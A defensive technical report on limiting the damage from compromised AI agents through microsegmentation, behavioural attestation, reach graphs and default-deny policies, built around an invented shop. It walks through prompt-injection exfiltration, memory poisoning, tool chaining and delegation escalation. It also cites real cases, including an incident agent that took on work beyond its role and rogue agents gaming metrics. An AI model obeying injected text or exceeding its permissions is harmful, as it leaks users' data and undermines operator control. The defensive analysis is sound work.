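# Microsegmentation and behavioural attestation for limiting the damage from a compromised AI agent

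## Compromised AI agents and two ways to limit the damage

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and credentials that carries out multi-step tasks for a user or an organisation. Organisations use agents to answer customers, search documents and run software, and give agents access tokens much like those they give to staff. Anyone who subverts an agent can therefore use its tokens without stealing them. Microsegmentation and behavioural attestation are two controls for limiting the damage. Microsegmentation divides a system into segments as small as a single program or agent and gives each a short list of permitted connections. Behavioural attestation compares what an agent does with declared limits, or with a record of its past behaviour, and withdraws trust if the agent departs from either.

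An online shop might use an AI agent to read customers' support tickets, look up their orders in a database and reply by email. An attacker submits a ticket about a late parcel and, below the complaint, adds an instruction to fetch the last five hundred customer records and email them to an outside address. The model receives the ticket and its operator's instructions as one stream of text, and it acts on both. The database and the mail server each check that the agent's token is genuine and that its role permits the operation. All the checks pass, so the agent sends out the records, and the logs show only permitted operations.

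The shop is invented, but Valenzuela performs a version of the attack in front of audiences. He describes it in *The Agent Identity Problem*, an essay for the security-training organisation SANS. An agent has to summarise a vendor's contract, which contains hidden instructions to collect every credential in the agent's context and post them to a web address. The user gets a clean summary, and the security team gets no alert.

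### How an agent becomes compromised

A compromised agent is one whose actions no longer serve its operator. The best-known cause is prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions like those in the ticket. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) attribute agents' vulnerability to it to language models themselves, which do not inherently separate trusted instructions from text that arrives as data, so a poisoned header in an astronomical image file works as well for an attacker as an email does. Poisoned memory takes longer to have an effect. An attacker plants a false fact or a standing instruction in the notes an agent keeps between sessions, and the agent acts on it in later work unrelated to the original message.

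Agents also read the descriptions of their tools, so a compromised tool is dangerous even before anyone uses it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains sign-in standards for the web, warns that a malicious tool server can word its descriptions so that an agent requests credentials it doesn't need or bypasses a safety check. Valenzuela observes that anyone who steals an agent's token can bypass the model and call the same services directly, without entering a password or facing a second login check.

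An agent's model can be swapped while its name and keys stay the same. The swap may be hostile or an ordinary update. In *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, Velida worries that a new version of the model behind his health-data assistant could start calling all twelve of its tools for every question. Lastly, an agent with sound inputs, keys and software may pursue a goal that nobody authorised, for instance by gaming the metric its operator uses to score it.

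Most of these causes appear in the list of ten agentic risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) published on 9 December after working with more than a hundred specialists. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario link incidents to most of the entries: EchoLeak for hijacked goals, an exploit of GitHub's tool server for the supply chain, an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, and the misbehaviour of Replit's coding agent for rogue agents. They name the incidents but say almost nothing about what happened in each, so the list is good evidence that such failures occur but gives little indication of how often.

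### Why the usual checks pass

Authentication checks which user or program is making a request, and authorisation checks whether the requester is allowed to do what it asks. A compromised agent that still runs under its genuine identity and permissions passes both checks. Li and colleagues call such an agent a "hijacked authorised agent".

At supercomputing centres, an agent inherits its user's login tickets and file permissions. If a scientist belongs to three projects, an agent she starts for one can access the datasets of all three. A hijacked agent can therefore move between projects without raising its privileges. It can also send stolen data out of the centre by including it in the text it has to send to the company that hosts its model. This text travels over an encrypted connection that the centre approved in advance, so scanners that look for confidential material in outgoing traffic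 cannot read it. Software that looks for unusual users misses the theft because a familiar user is running a familiar program.

Valenzuela nevertheless counts eight of OWASP's ten risks as failures of identity and authorisation. The disagreement is about how specific the authorisation is. The shop's rule was that support agents may read customer records. A rule that this agent may read only the record of the customer whose ticket it is handling would have stopped the export. Much behavioural attestation is authorisation of this narrower kind. The limits that Li and colleagues declare, for example, cover file paths, network addresses, tools and quantities of data. These limits go beyond ordinary practice in two ways. They belong to a task, whereas permissions usually belong to a user, and they can apply to a running total, so that five hundred lookups may breach a limit that no single lookup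 would.

An enforcement system can observe only an agent's behaviour, so both works overstate what it can do when they describe checking the agent's intent. An attacker who can reach their goal through permitted behaviour will get past it. *Managing Malevolent AI Agents*, from ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, sets the more attainable aim that an agent that misbehaves should be unable to cause material harm.

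### Segments, enforcement points and verifiers

An agent's blast radius is everything that an attacker who compromises it could read, change or steer, directly or indirectly. For the support agent, it starts with the customer database and the mail server. It grows through lateral movement, the spread from one compromised system to others it can reach. *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* (Gambo and Almulhem, 2026) describes this danger on factory networks, where a flat layout lets an attacker who has compromised one device gain access to the rest.

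Steering is easy to overlook because it needs no further access. *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from the security vendor Snyk, follows a fictional agent called Indexer that maintains a company's search index. A planted memo, written like ordinary product guidance, leads Indexer to rank seldom-opened documents low. Security advisories drop out of the search results although nobody deletes them, and a compliance review misses a known vulnerability. Indexer's blast radius includes all the people and agents who rely on the index.

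A segment is one or more components that can exchange data with the rest of the system only where a rule permits it. Companies have long divided their networks into virtual local networks with firewalls at the borders. Gambo and Almulhem note that this gives no control over traffic between two devices on the same virtual network. Administrators also find such divisions slow to reconfigure and easy to get wrong. Microsegmentation shrinks the segment to one workload, process or agent. In the shop, the support agent's segment might permit a connection to the order database and another to a mail service that can reply only to the ticket's author. The agent then could not reach the outside address, whatever the ticket said.

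An enforcement point allows or refuses each connection or action, and a verifier checks evidence about the agent and issues a verdict. Both must be outside the agent, because rules that exist only in its prompt fail when the agent is compromised. The published designs also assume that the attacker cannot tamper with either component. In Gambo and Almulhem's design, the attacker cannot corrupt the layer that applies the rules. In Li and colleagues' design, the attacker starts without administrator rights on the cluster and does not control the verifier's signing keys. These assumptions no longer hold if an operator lets an agent administer its own firewall or run with rights over the machine that monitors it.

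### Zero trust and remote attestation

Microsegmentation grew out of zero trust, the principle that no user or machine should be trusted just because it is inside a network. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularised the term "zero trust" in 2010 in response to the common practice of guarding a network's edge and trusting everything behind it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned the principle into a reference design in 2020, in its Special Publication 800-207. In this design, a policy decision point contains a policy engine, which decides whether to allow each request, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision through a policy enforcement point. The enforcement point sits in the path of the traffic and opens or blocks the connection.

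In 2023, NIST Special Publication 800-207A extended the design to cloud services, where the parties to a connection are mostly programs. The extension therefore relies on separate rules for each pair of services and on workload identity, a short-lived cryptographic credential issued to a running program rather than to a person or a network address. An agent that calls a tool is also a program calling a service, so the design applies with little change. Valenzuela would put a proxy between the agent and its tools to authorise each action.

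*Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys zero trust for cooperating language models and lists its principles as explicit verification, least privilege and continuous monitoring. Least privilege leads to small segments. Under continuous monitoring, as the survey describes it, any departure from established patterns is grounds for a new assessment and perhaps for containment. This is close to behavioural attestation.

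Attestation itself has a separate ancestry. It is signed evidence about a system's state or conduct, which another party checks before relying on the system, and engineers call it remote when that party sits on a different machine. Early schemes dealt with the way a computer starts. Each piece of software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next piece before handing over control, and a security chip folds the fingerprints one after another into a register:

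new value = H(old value ‖ fingerprint of the next component)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each value depends on all earlier ones, so malicious software that starts late cannot remove the trace of a tampered component that started early. The chip signs the final value and a fresh random number from the verifier, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The verifier then compares the value with the one that approved software would produce. Later schemes extended the evidence to programs loaded after startup, and then to properties of a running program, such as the order in which it executes its instructions.

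For an agent, a matching fingerprint proves rather little. Prompt injection alters no program file. Two agents on the same underlying model can behave in fundamentally different ways because their contexts differ, and the OpenID Foundation points out that current systems have no standard way to represent the difference. Evidence about software state still helps against some kinds of compromise:

| Kind of compromise | Authentication and role-based authorisation | Attestation of software state |
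|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Pass | Passes, since only the context has changed |
| Poisoned memory | Pass | Passes unless the evidence covers stored memory |
| Subverted tool | Pass | Fails only if the evidence covers the tool and the tool has changed since approval |
| Stolen key | Pass, unless the key works only on the agent's own machine | Fails, because the thief's machine cannot produce the evidence |
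| Swapped model | Pass | Fails if the operator can fingerprint the model, which is seldom possible with a model rented from a provider |
| Unauthorised goal of the agent's own | Pass while the agent keeps to access it already holds | Passes |

The rows where every check passes are the reason for looking at conduct.

### Rogue agents and the senses of "behavioural attestation"

The last entry on OWASP's list is the rogue agent, a kind of compromised agent. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a vendor's restatement of the list, defines it as an agent that has become malicious or compromised and deviates from its intended function or authorised scope, for example through goal drift, gaming its reward or copying itself. This can happen without an attacker. Snyk cites a precedent from before language models. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital left one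 server running dormant code from 2003, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes on trades that were all technically valid and authorised. Li and colleagues use "rogue agent" differently, to mean an intruder that authentication blocks.

OWASP recommends using both controls together against this risk. Velida quotes the guidelines as requiring signed, unalterable logs of every action, trust zones with strict rules on communication between them, watchdog agents that check their peers' behaviour, and kill switches with credential revocation. OWASP's other entries also include behavioural checks. Against goal hijack, in LatticeFlow AI's version, the operator should establish a baseline of the agent's goals, tool-use patterns and properties that should never change, and raise an alert on deviations. Against the exploitation of human trust, the operator should compare the agent's sequence of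 actions with an approved workflow to detect skipped validation steps.

This general advice leaves the operator to decide how large a deviation is suspicious. Velida proposes thresholds for his own assistant, which normally calls one to three tools in a turn. He would consider more than five calls suspicious and more than ten a sign that the assistant is almost certainly rogue. These thresholds come from knowing one small system well and would not apply to an agent with a different job.

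The term "behavioural attestation" has no settled meaning. Li and colleagues, who built a system called AEGIS around it, mean a continuous check of an agent's actions against declared limits. Snyk means periodic verification that the agent is still within its declared scope. It contrasts this with identity attestation, which would have kept confirming that Indexer was Indexer throughout the drift. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, means behavioural biometrics, which use a statistical picture of how an agent normally acts as continuing proof of its identity, beyond its cryptographic keys. Others use the term for probing, where the operator gives the agent test tasks from time to time and judges its answers.

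A vendor asked for behavioural attestation may supply declared limits, a statistical model of the agent's usual behaviour, or probing, and these fail in different ways. Declared limits give a clear verdict on each action, but somebody has to write them, and they don't catch harm done within them. A statistical model doesn't require the operator to write limits, but it raises alarms whenever the agent's legitimate work changes. Probing shows only how an agent responds to the probes, and an agent hijacked by one particular ticket may still respond to them correctly.

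From here on, behavioural attestation means a check on what an agent did at run time. The check can compare the agent's behaviour with a behaviour profile, which is a set of declared limits for one agent or task, or with a baseline, which is a statistical description of how an agent or a group of similar agents behaved over a stated period. This report uses the separate term probing for test tasks.

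## Mapping what a compromised agent could reach

An agent's blast radius includes what an attacker can reach indirectly, so an operator cannot determine it from the agent's own list of permissions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation among language-model agents, describes methods that use a graph instead. The operator draws the system as points joined by arrows, and an agent's blast radius is every point that can be reached by following the arrows from that agent.

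The points on the map are the agents, models, tools, data stores, memories and credentials. WWT's *Old Principles, New Battlefield*, a blog post from a technology integrator, recommends listing them before deploying any agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds network routes, delegated tokens and services that will act on an agent's behalf. The operator then draws an arrow from X to Y if an attacker who has compromised X could read, change or steer Y.

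It is safer for the map to include arrows that need a person's approval, because that person may approve a request without checking it carefully. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* counts only what a compromise can reach before someone has to make a new authorisation decision, so an operator using that definition could leave these arrows out.

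### A shop with three agents

Suppose the online shop now has three agents. The support agent S answers tickets, the reporting agent R writes weekly sales reports, and the coding agent C maintains the website. The shop also has a ticket store T with 10,000 records, a customer database D with 200,000, a code repository G, a deployment service P, a mail gateway E and a shared memory M for the agents' notes. On a flat network, where every component accepts connections from every other, S can reach all eight other components.

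The operator replaces the flat network with a short list of permitted connections. S may use T, E and M. R may use D and M. C may use G and P. Each agent now has only what its job requires, and S has no connection to the customer database. To find what S can still reach, the operator follows the arrows:

1. S can use T, E and M, so these three are in its reach.
2. R reads M before it writes a report. Anyone who can write to M can therefore steer R, so R is in reach too.
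3. R can query D, which adds D.
4. No arrow from these five leads to C, G or P, so the search ends.

The rules have reduced S's reach from eight components to five, but they don't protect any customer records. An attacker could submit a ticket that instructs S to save a note saying that every sales report must include the full customer list. R reads the note, queries D and saves its draft in M. S picks up the draft and mails it out through E. Every step uses a permitted connection. Restricting E to replies to the ticket's author would not help, because the attacker is the author.

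If the operator gives S and R separate memories, the arrow from S's notes to R disappears:

| Design | Other components that S reaches | Records exposed through S | Route from D to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 8 of 8 | 210,000 | S reads D directly |
| Rules with a common memory | 5 of 8 | 210,000 | D, R, M, S, E |
| Rules with separate memories | 3 of 9 | 10,000 | None |

The total rises to nine because there are now two memories. S can still mail out the 10,000 tickets because its work requires both T and E.

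For simplicity, the example leaves out models and credentials. If all three agents rent the same model, the map needs another point for that model, with an arrow to each agent. If someone has left the password for D in the code repository, G, the map also needs an arrow from G to D, and C can reach the customer records after all.

### Reach and expected loss

For an agent i, the blast radius is the set

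reach(i) = {y ≠ i : a path of arrows leads from i to y}

Let v(y) be the loss if an attacker gains control of component y, and let p(i) be the probability that an attacker compromises agent i directly within some period, such as a year. Then

expected loss = Σ p(i) · V(i) over all agents i, where V(i) = Σ v(y) over all y in reach(i)

As Anthropic's deputy head of security, Clinton (2026) uses a quick version of V(i), described in *Zero risk isn't the job*, that multiplies scope by severity. The formula is deliberately crude. It scores reading a database the same as corrupting it, counts a shared component twice if two agents are compromised in the same year, and assumes that every arrow can be followed. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the last assumption by defining a path's risk as the probability that the agent takes it, multiplied by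 the probability that it then ends in harm.

An operator can estimate v(y) from the number of records or the cost of an outage, but has no comparable basis for estimating p(i), which varies with the model, the attacker and the route. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) attacked a chain of four agents in which an executor acts on a validator's approval. Without safeguards, poisoning the shared memory led the executor to take the unsafe action in every trial, while a forged approval hidden in a retrieved document never did.

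Neither figure would work as a value of p(i). The experimenters produced the 100% by replacing the validator with a routine that forged approvals, so it measures what happens after a compromise. The 0% comes from one model and 24 unsafe tasks, each run three times. The hidden text still did damage, because it led the validator to refuse 59% of the legitimate tasks. Clinton reports that newer models resist injected instructions better but still fail sometimes, so any measured value also goes out of date.

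*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) avoids the problem by testing as though the model were already compromised. It inserts the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one and observes what the surrounding system lets through. Before anyone runs a test, a map of the agent's reach also shows what that system would allow if the agent were compromised.

The answer is enough to compare two designs. If a change takes components out of some agents' reach, adds none to any other's, and makes no agent easier to compromise, the expected loss cannot rise, whatever the probabilities are. Splitting the shop's memory cuts the records exposed through S by a factor of 21, so S would have to become 21 times as likely to be compromised to cancel the gain.

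Ranking the agents within one design is less certain. After the split, R exposes 200,000 records and S exposes 10,000, so R is the greater risk unless S is more than twenty times as likely to be compromised. It could be, because it reads messages from strangers all day. Clinton starts his reviews by asking what untrusted content an agent takes in, and he puts the agent-specific risk near zero if there is none. R also takes in untrusted content, because customers type their own names and delivery notes into D, which R reads.

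### Arrows that inventories miss

Shared memory is easy to miss because inventories list it as storage, but it also carries messages. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a leak that involves no attacker. A research group's agent saves one user's preferred crystallography methods in a common "playbook", and later reveals her unpublished research direction when a colleague asks what the group is doing.

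Separating the official memories may not be enough either. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on agents whose system prompts gave them misaligned goals. With the memory interface switched off, some passed those goals on through shared files. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined 14 deployments and found similar openings between agents that weren't meant to work together. In one coding test, separate attempts shared a workspace during scoring and could overwrite each other's results. If S and R both have a folder on the shop's file server, splitting M does not isolate them from each other.

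Delegating tasks connects agents that have different powers. In an example from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a user asks one agent to read a new text message, which contains an order to have an app uninstalled. The agent has no power to do this itself, but it forwards the order to a second agent that controls the phone's settings. A map of permissions alone would omit such messages, so *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) draws separate graphs for who can send messages, who can authorise an action and who can request it.

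Clinton describes a connection that his team at Anthropic missed. The team had an agent for handling incidents that could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents. The worst outcome they could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. In November 2025 they moved the agent to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, saw that no human had arrived, and asked a second agent over Slack to write the fix. The second agent had access to the code, and the first had been able to reach it through Slack even before the model change. A human reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm followed.

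Muruaga proves that delegation need not widen the blast radius. In his scheme, a delegate receives only those of the delegator's permissions that its own role also allows, and whatever the delegator has already used of a shared damage budget counts against the delegate too. The delegate can therefore never reach anything the delegator couldn't. The theorem doesn't cover the incident agent or the shop's reporting agent, because the agent that takes the request acts under its own permissions.

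An agent that inherits a user's credentials can reach more than its inventory entry lists. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a coding agent that signs in with a common type of GitHub token gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. If C runs on a developer's token, its arrow to G should become separate arrows to every repository she can access.

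A healthcare governance professional interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worried that people could also inherit access from an agent. An employee with access to patient data might create an agent and share it with a colleague, who could then see the data through it. Tool servers can also treat all users alike. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) studied a production database that agents reached through one shared session with no limits per user, so anyone who could connect could also write to it.

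### Harmless tools that are harmful together

The attack hidden in the late-parcel ticket needed only a tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email. A review that checks tools one at a time would approve both. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) traces this gap to an old distinction in computer security: a program's permission to read data does not limit where it then sends that data.

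The harm appears on the graph as a path, and Snyk names three conditions for it: a way in, something to steal and a way out. In Snyk's example, which is much like the shop's case, a coding agent read tickets that anyone could submit, could open local files that might hold passwords, and could make web requests. The shop's support agent meets all three conditions even with its own memory, because T supplies both the planted instructions and the records, and E sends the records out.

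*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the tools needed for a data leak are. It examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The researchers confirmed that 487 tools could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. In total, 1,062 tools could do at least one of these jobs, but only two could do all three, so a search for single tools that could leak data on their own would have found only those two. When the researchers assembled ten chains from separate tools, nine leaked data, and the attack worked on five of seven models. The success rates date from 2025 and may be lower on current models, but the tools' capabilities do not depend on the model.

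The path can also end inside the organisation. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a database tool that is approved for confidential data and feeds a planning tool with weaker access controls. The first tool can influence the next without passing on data. Xie and colleagues tested skills, which are packaged procedures that an agent can load, and found that audit-like remarks from one skill raised the next step's rate of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. The agent treated the remarks as approval, although they gave no order or permission.

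Invariant Labs (2025), Snyk's research division, argues that a security review must consider every possible combination of an agent's tools. For 40 tools, that is more than a trillion sets. *X-AgentRed* (2026) instead checks ordered pairs, of which 40 tools have only 1,560. It draws an arrow from one tool to another if the first produces something the second needs, then follows the arrows to find longer chains. This method produces false alarms because a tool may need several things at once, and an arrow shows only that one of them is available.

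### Declared permissions and observed traffic

An operator can draw the arrows from declared permissions, such as access rules and tool lists, or from the connections that monitoring software records. A map based on declared permissions contains many unused arrows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's finding that identities in the cloud systems it analysed used 1% of their permissions. The unused arrows belong on the map because an attacker can use permissions that the agent has never used. According to WWT, the intruding agents in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face moved laterally along paths that already existed.

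Schiffer, an architect at the segmentation vendor Akamai, argues for mapping an agent's reach from observed traffic. In his view, application logs record what an agent meant to do, whereas network monitoring shows which connections it made, including those to databases and test models that nobody had registered. He is right about unregistered systems, but connection records don't show what a recipient did because of the text it received, and they don't include connections that haven't happened yet. Before November 2025, for example, no traffic record at Anthropic would have shown the incident agent asking for a code change.

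The two maps of the shop would differ in these places:

| Arrow | Map from declared permissions | Map from observed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| C to P, unused since the last release | Present | Absent |
| M to R | Present only if the operator recognises that notes can steer R | Shows that R connects to M, but not that R obeys a note |
| C to the developer's other repositories | Absent if the list names only G | Absent until C opens one |
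| R to a test database that nobody registered | Absent | Present |

To calculate reach, the operator should combine the arrows from the declared map and the traffic map, then add any that both miss, such as those through shared notes and inherited tokens. The operator should also consider removing permissions that appear only in the declared map, and find out why any arrows appear only in the traffic.

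Either map can go out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of the 464 tool servers confirmed in a July 2026 internet scan, or 41.6%, were missing from the next scan three days later. Servers inside a company probably change more slowly, but an operator still has to recalculate an agent's reach whenever someone adds a tool, shares a memory or issues a token.

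## Dividing models, agents and data stores into segments

Operators can use a map of what an agent can reach to identify which connections to remove. Removing them requires components that can block requests, but each component can only check the information available to it, such as addresses for a firewall or rows for a database. Most designs therefore check the same request in several places.

### One request from start to finish

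Suppose the support agent S is working on a ticket from customer 88 and needs that customer's earlier tickets from the ticket store T. A gateway stands in front of T. The request passes through five steps:

1. Identity: When S starts, an identity service on the same machine asks the operating system which program is running, under which account and from which software image. If the answers match an entry that the operator registered, the service gives S a certificate bearing the name shop/agents/support, valid for perhaps an hour.
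2. Mutual authentication: S and the gateway show each other their certificates, and each proves that it holds the matching private key.
3. Decision: The gateway sends the policy engine the caller's name, the function (read tickets), the argument (customer 88) and the task. The engine answers "allow" or "refuse", sometimes with a condition such as a maximum number of rows.
4. Enforcement: The gateway fetches T's password from a vault that S cannot open, runs the query and returns the rows.
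5. Logging: The gateway records the caller, task, function, argument, verdict and number of rows.

The usual standard for issuing the identity is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. It specifies the format of the name and certificate, and how a program collects them from the local service. The program doesn't need a password to collect them, so it doesn't have to store one that an attacker could find.

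CallSphere's vendor guide *Zero trust architecture for Claude AI agents explained* recommends a policy engine that holds no connections and changes nothing, so that the operator can test it exhaustively with made-up requests. Each request should include the agent's task because the checks should establish on whose behalf the agent is acting, as OpenAI also advises.

Many organisations have only parts of this chain. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes deployments in which the user signs in with one identity provider, the agent's tools use separate logins, and requests are not tied to a program with a verified identity. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity vendor Aembit of 228 IT and security professionals, 43% of whom used shared service accounts for agents and 68% of whom could not tell agents' activity from people's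 in their logs.

The certificate identifies only a program, so a hijacked S still passes the first two steps. Only the policy decision can stop it, and only if the rules distinguish the attacker's request from the customer's.

### What each layer can distinguish

Network rules match addresses and ports. They can allow S's machine to connect to the gateway and block it from the customer database D or a server on the internet, but they cannot filter by which program on that machine opened the connection or by what an encrypted connection carries. Addresses also change as cloud programs start and stop. As alternatives to address-based rules, Gambo and Almulhem list rules for groups of machines with the same access needs and rules for labels. A rule for everything labelled "support agent" still works when S restarts at a new address.

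Process rules also check which program is making the connection. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its sandbox software OpenShell allows a connection only if the destination, port and program all match an entry in the policy. One of NVIDIA's sample policies lets the version-control program git reach GitHub and the installer pip reach Python's package index, but the agent's own program can reach neither. This stops a script that the agent has just written from contacting GitHub directly, but it doesn't stop the script from starting git.

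The segmentation vendor Akamai calls process-level control "the silver bullet" for threats such as tool chaining, which means combining individually harmless tools to cause harm. But process-level control offers little protection against the attack on the shop, because the same program reads the tickets and sends the mail whether or not S is hijacked.

Kernel confinement limits what a program can do on its own machine. On Linux, Landlock restricts the files a program can open, and seccomp restricts its system calls, which are its requests to the operating system's kernel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise from February 2026 that shows why restricting file access matters. A researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the user's cloud credentials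 file and send its contents to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that look for injected instructions had nothing to detect, because the user had supplied the prompt. A rule that blocked access to the credentials folder would have worked regardless of who gave the instructions.

Kernel rules can't distinguish good reasons for opening a permitted file from bad ones, and a flaw in the kernel defeats every rule it enforces. Anthropic therefore designed Cowork, its agent for office work, around a virtual machine with a separate kernel. Of the six main isolation mechanisms, two are outside that kernel and would keep working even if an agent gained full control inside the virtual machine. The isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which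 it concedes is not live monitoring.

A tool gateway can inspect which function an agent calls and with which arguments. For web services, OpenShell's proxy can decrypt a request and check its method and path, which according to NVIDIA lets an operator allow reads through an interface and block writes. In the shop, a gateway could enforce the rule that S replies only to the ticket's author. How much it can check depends on how the developer designed the tool. If S calls a function that accepts any database query as text, the gateway has only one long string to check. The newsletter Resilient Cyber therefore recommends queries with fixed wording and a few blanks to fill in. Even then, a gateway can't reliably detect whether the free text of an email contains something S shouldn't disclose.

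Data rules determine which rows, customers and memories a request can access. The database can apply them itself, so they hold even if the gateway has a fault. In the map of the shop, all 10,000 tickets were exposed through S. If T returns only the tickets of the customer whose case is open, a hijacked S can read only a handful, and it can mail them only to the customer who wrote them. The customer number must come from the ticket queue, because a hijacked S could supply any number. Data rules do not limit what S does with rows it has legitimately read.

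### A default-deny policy for the support agent

Under default deny, the enforcement points refuse every request that no rule allows. A policy for S could look like this:

```
default: deny
log: every decision

agent S
  identity:  shop/agents/support
  program:   /opt/support/agent

  network:                      # firewall and process rules
    allow  tool-gateway  port 443
    allow  model-gateway port 443

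  files:                        # kernel
    read        /opt/support
    read, write /work/{task.id}
    run as an ordinary user; no administrator rights

  tools:                        # gateway; "task" comes from the queue
    allow tickets.read(customer)
          if customer == task.customer   max 50 rows per task
    allow mail.reply(address, text)
          if address == task.author      max 3 per task
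    allow memory.read(space), memory.write(space)
          if space == "S/" + task.customer
```

The network section has no line for D, the other agents or the internet, so S cannot reach them. S also cannot reach the mail gateway E directly, because all its mail goes through the tool gateway. Each customer has a separate memory space, which keeps a note planted by one customer out of another's case. T should have a matching policy that accepts connections only from the tool gateway. Otherwise, a program that found another route to T could skip all the argument checks.

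The policy engine sets these rules separately for each task. The newsletter Agentic Mesh extends this with "execution grants", short-lived permits for a single operation, such as running the tests in one repository for the next five minutes. The component that runs the tool checks the permit and its parameters. An agent that delegates work passes on a permit narrower than its own. The drawbacks are that another service must be available whenever an agent acts, and somebody has to describe each task precisely enough for that service to evaluate it.

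### How large to make a segment

With one segment per agent, an operator writes one policy for each agent and keeps it for as long as the agent has the same job. If an instruction hijacks the agent while it handles one ticket, files left on its disk or text left in its context may still affect it during the next.

Giving each task its own segment removes those leftovers. The operator starts a fresh container for each ticket and destroys it afterwards. Anthropic does something similar for code that Claude runs in its chat product, where files last for one session. Planted instructions then survive only in stores that outlive the task, such as the memory M. Starting containers takes time, and an agent whose work runs for days has no convenient point to switch to a fresh one.

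Segments can also be based on the sensitivity of data. David Brauchler of the security consultancy NCC Group, quoted in VentureBeat, wants AI systems to take on the trust level of whatever they process, so that an agent that has read untrusted text has restricted capabilities. This approach needs few segments and addresses prompt injection directly, but everything at one trust level shares a segment. S and R both read text from customers, so a rule based only on trust level would put them back in the same segment.

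For the shop, a reasonable combination is network and file rules for each agent, data rules for each task, and a lower trust level for any agent that reads strangers' messages. The operator can write the rules for three agents by hand. For industrial networks with many devices, Gambo and Almulhem automate the grouping by clustering devices according to their traffic. On a public data set of industrial traffic, their best variant formed segments with a purity of 0.999, so almost every segment contained traffic of a single kind. This score measures how well the method sorted recorded traffic, not how much legitimate work the segments would interrupt in a running plant.

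### Where to put the model and the credentials

S has to send text to a model, so it needs an open route to one. The simplest arrangement is to let S connect to the provider with its own key, but an attacker who steals that key can use it from anywhere. If the rule restricts only the address, a hijacked S can also connect to the provider with somebody else's key. Anthropic closed such a gap in Cowork by making its proxy accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

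In NVIDIA's arrangement, the agent has only a local name for the model. NVIDIA (2026) says a gateway adds the key and forwards the request, and the baseline policy does not list the provider's public address. An attacker who steals something from the sandbox therefore cannot use it to call the provider from inside it. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's router can also send sensitive queries to models on the operator's own hardware, so those queries stay on site.

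*Scaling Managed Agents* describes in detail how Anthropic moved other credentials out of the agent's environment. Its hosted agents originally ran in the same container as their tokens and the code Claude wrote. An attacker who injected an instruction only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrower tokens but decided that they rely on an assumption about what the model cannot do with limited access, and that this assumption weakens as models improve.

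Anthropic now keeps the tokens for external tools in a vault. The agent sends a session token to a proxy, which looks up the real credential and calls the tool. For code repositories, Anthropic uses the repository's token to clone the code into the sandbox at the start, and connects the token to the sandbox's Git remote, the link back to the repository. Git can then push and pull changes without the agent handling the token. The post doesn't explain what prevents generated code from reading the token out of Git's configuration, where remotes often store it. An operator who copies the method should check whether generated code can do this.

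Although a vault stops an attacker from stealing a credential, a hijacked agent can still ask the proxy to use it, so the shop's policy also limits the arguments in the agent's requests.

### The Anthropic and NVIDIA designs

In April 2026, VentureBeat compared Anthropic's Managed Agents with NVIDIA's NemoClaw. Managed Agents, which Anthropic launched in public beta on 8 April, separates the loop that calls the model from the place where code runs. NemoClaw, which NVIDIA released as an early preview on 16 March, runs the open-source agent OpenClaw inside OpenShell. It keeps the loop and the code execution together and puts controls around both.

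| | Anthropic's Managed Agents | NVIDIA's NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's control loop | Outside the sandbox | Inside the sandbox |
| Code written by the agent | In a disposable container | In the agent's own sandbox |
| Tool credentials | In a vault, behind a proxy | Messaging tokens inside the sandbox |
| Model credentials | Outside the sandbox | On the host, behind a gateway |
| After a crash | A new loop resumes from an outside log | State disappears with the sandbox |
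| Operator's routine work | Reading session traces | Approving each new destination |

VentureBeat prefers Anthropic's design because it "removes credentials from the blast radius entirely". The design does prevent a hijacked agent from stealing the credentials, but the agent can still change the services behind the proxy, so those services stay within the blast radius as this report defines it. VentureBeat also credits NVIDIA with "intent verification", but the network checks in NVIDIA's documentation compare destinations, ports, programs, methods and paths, not intent.

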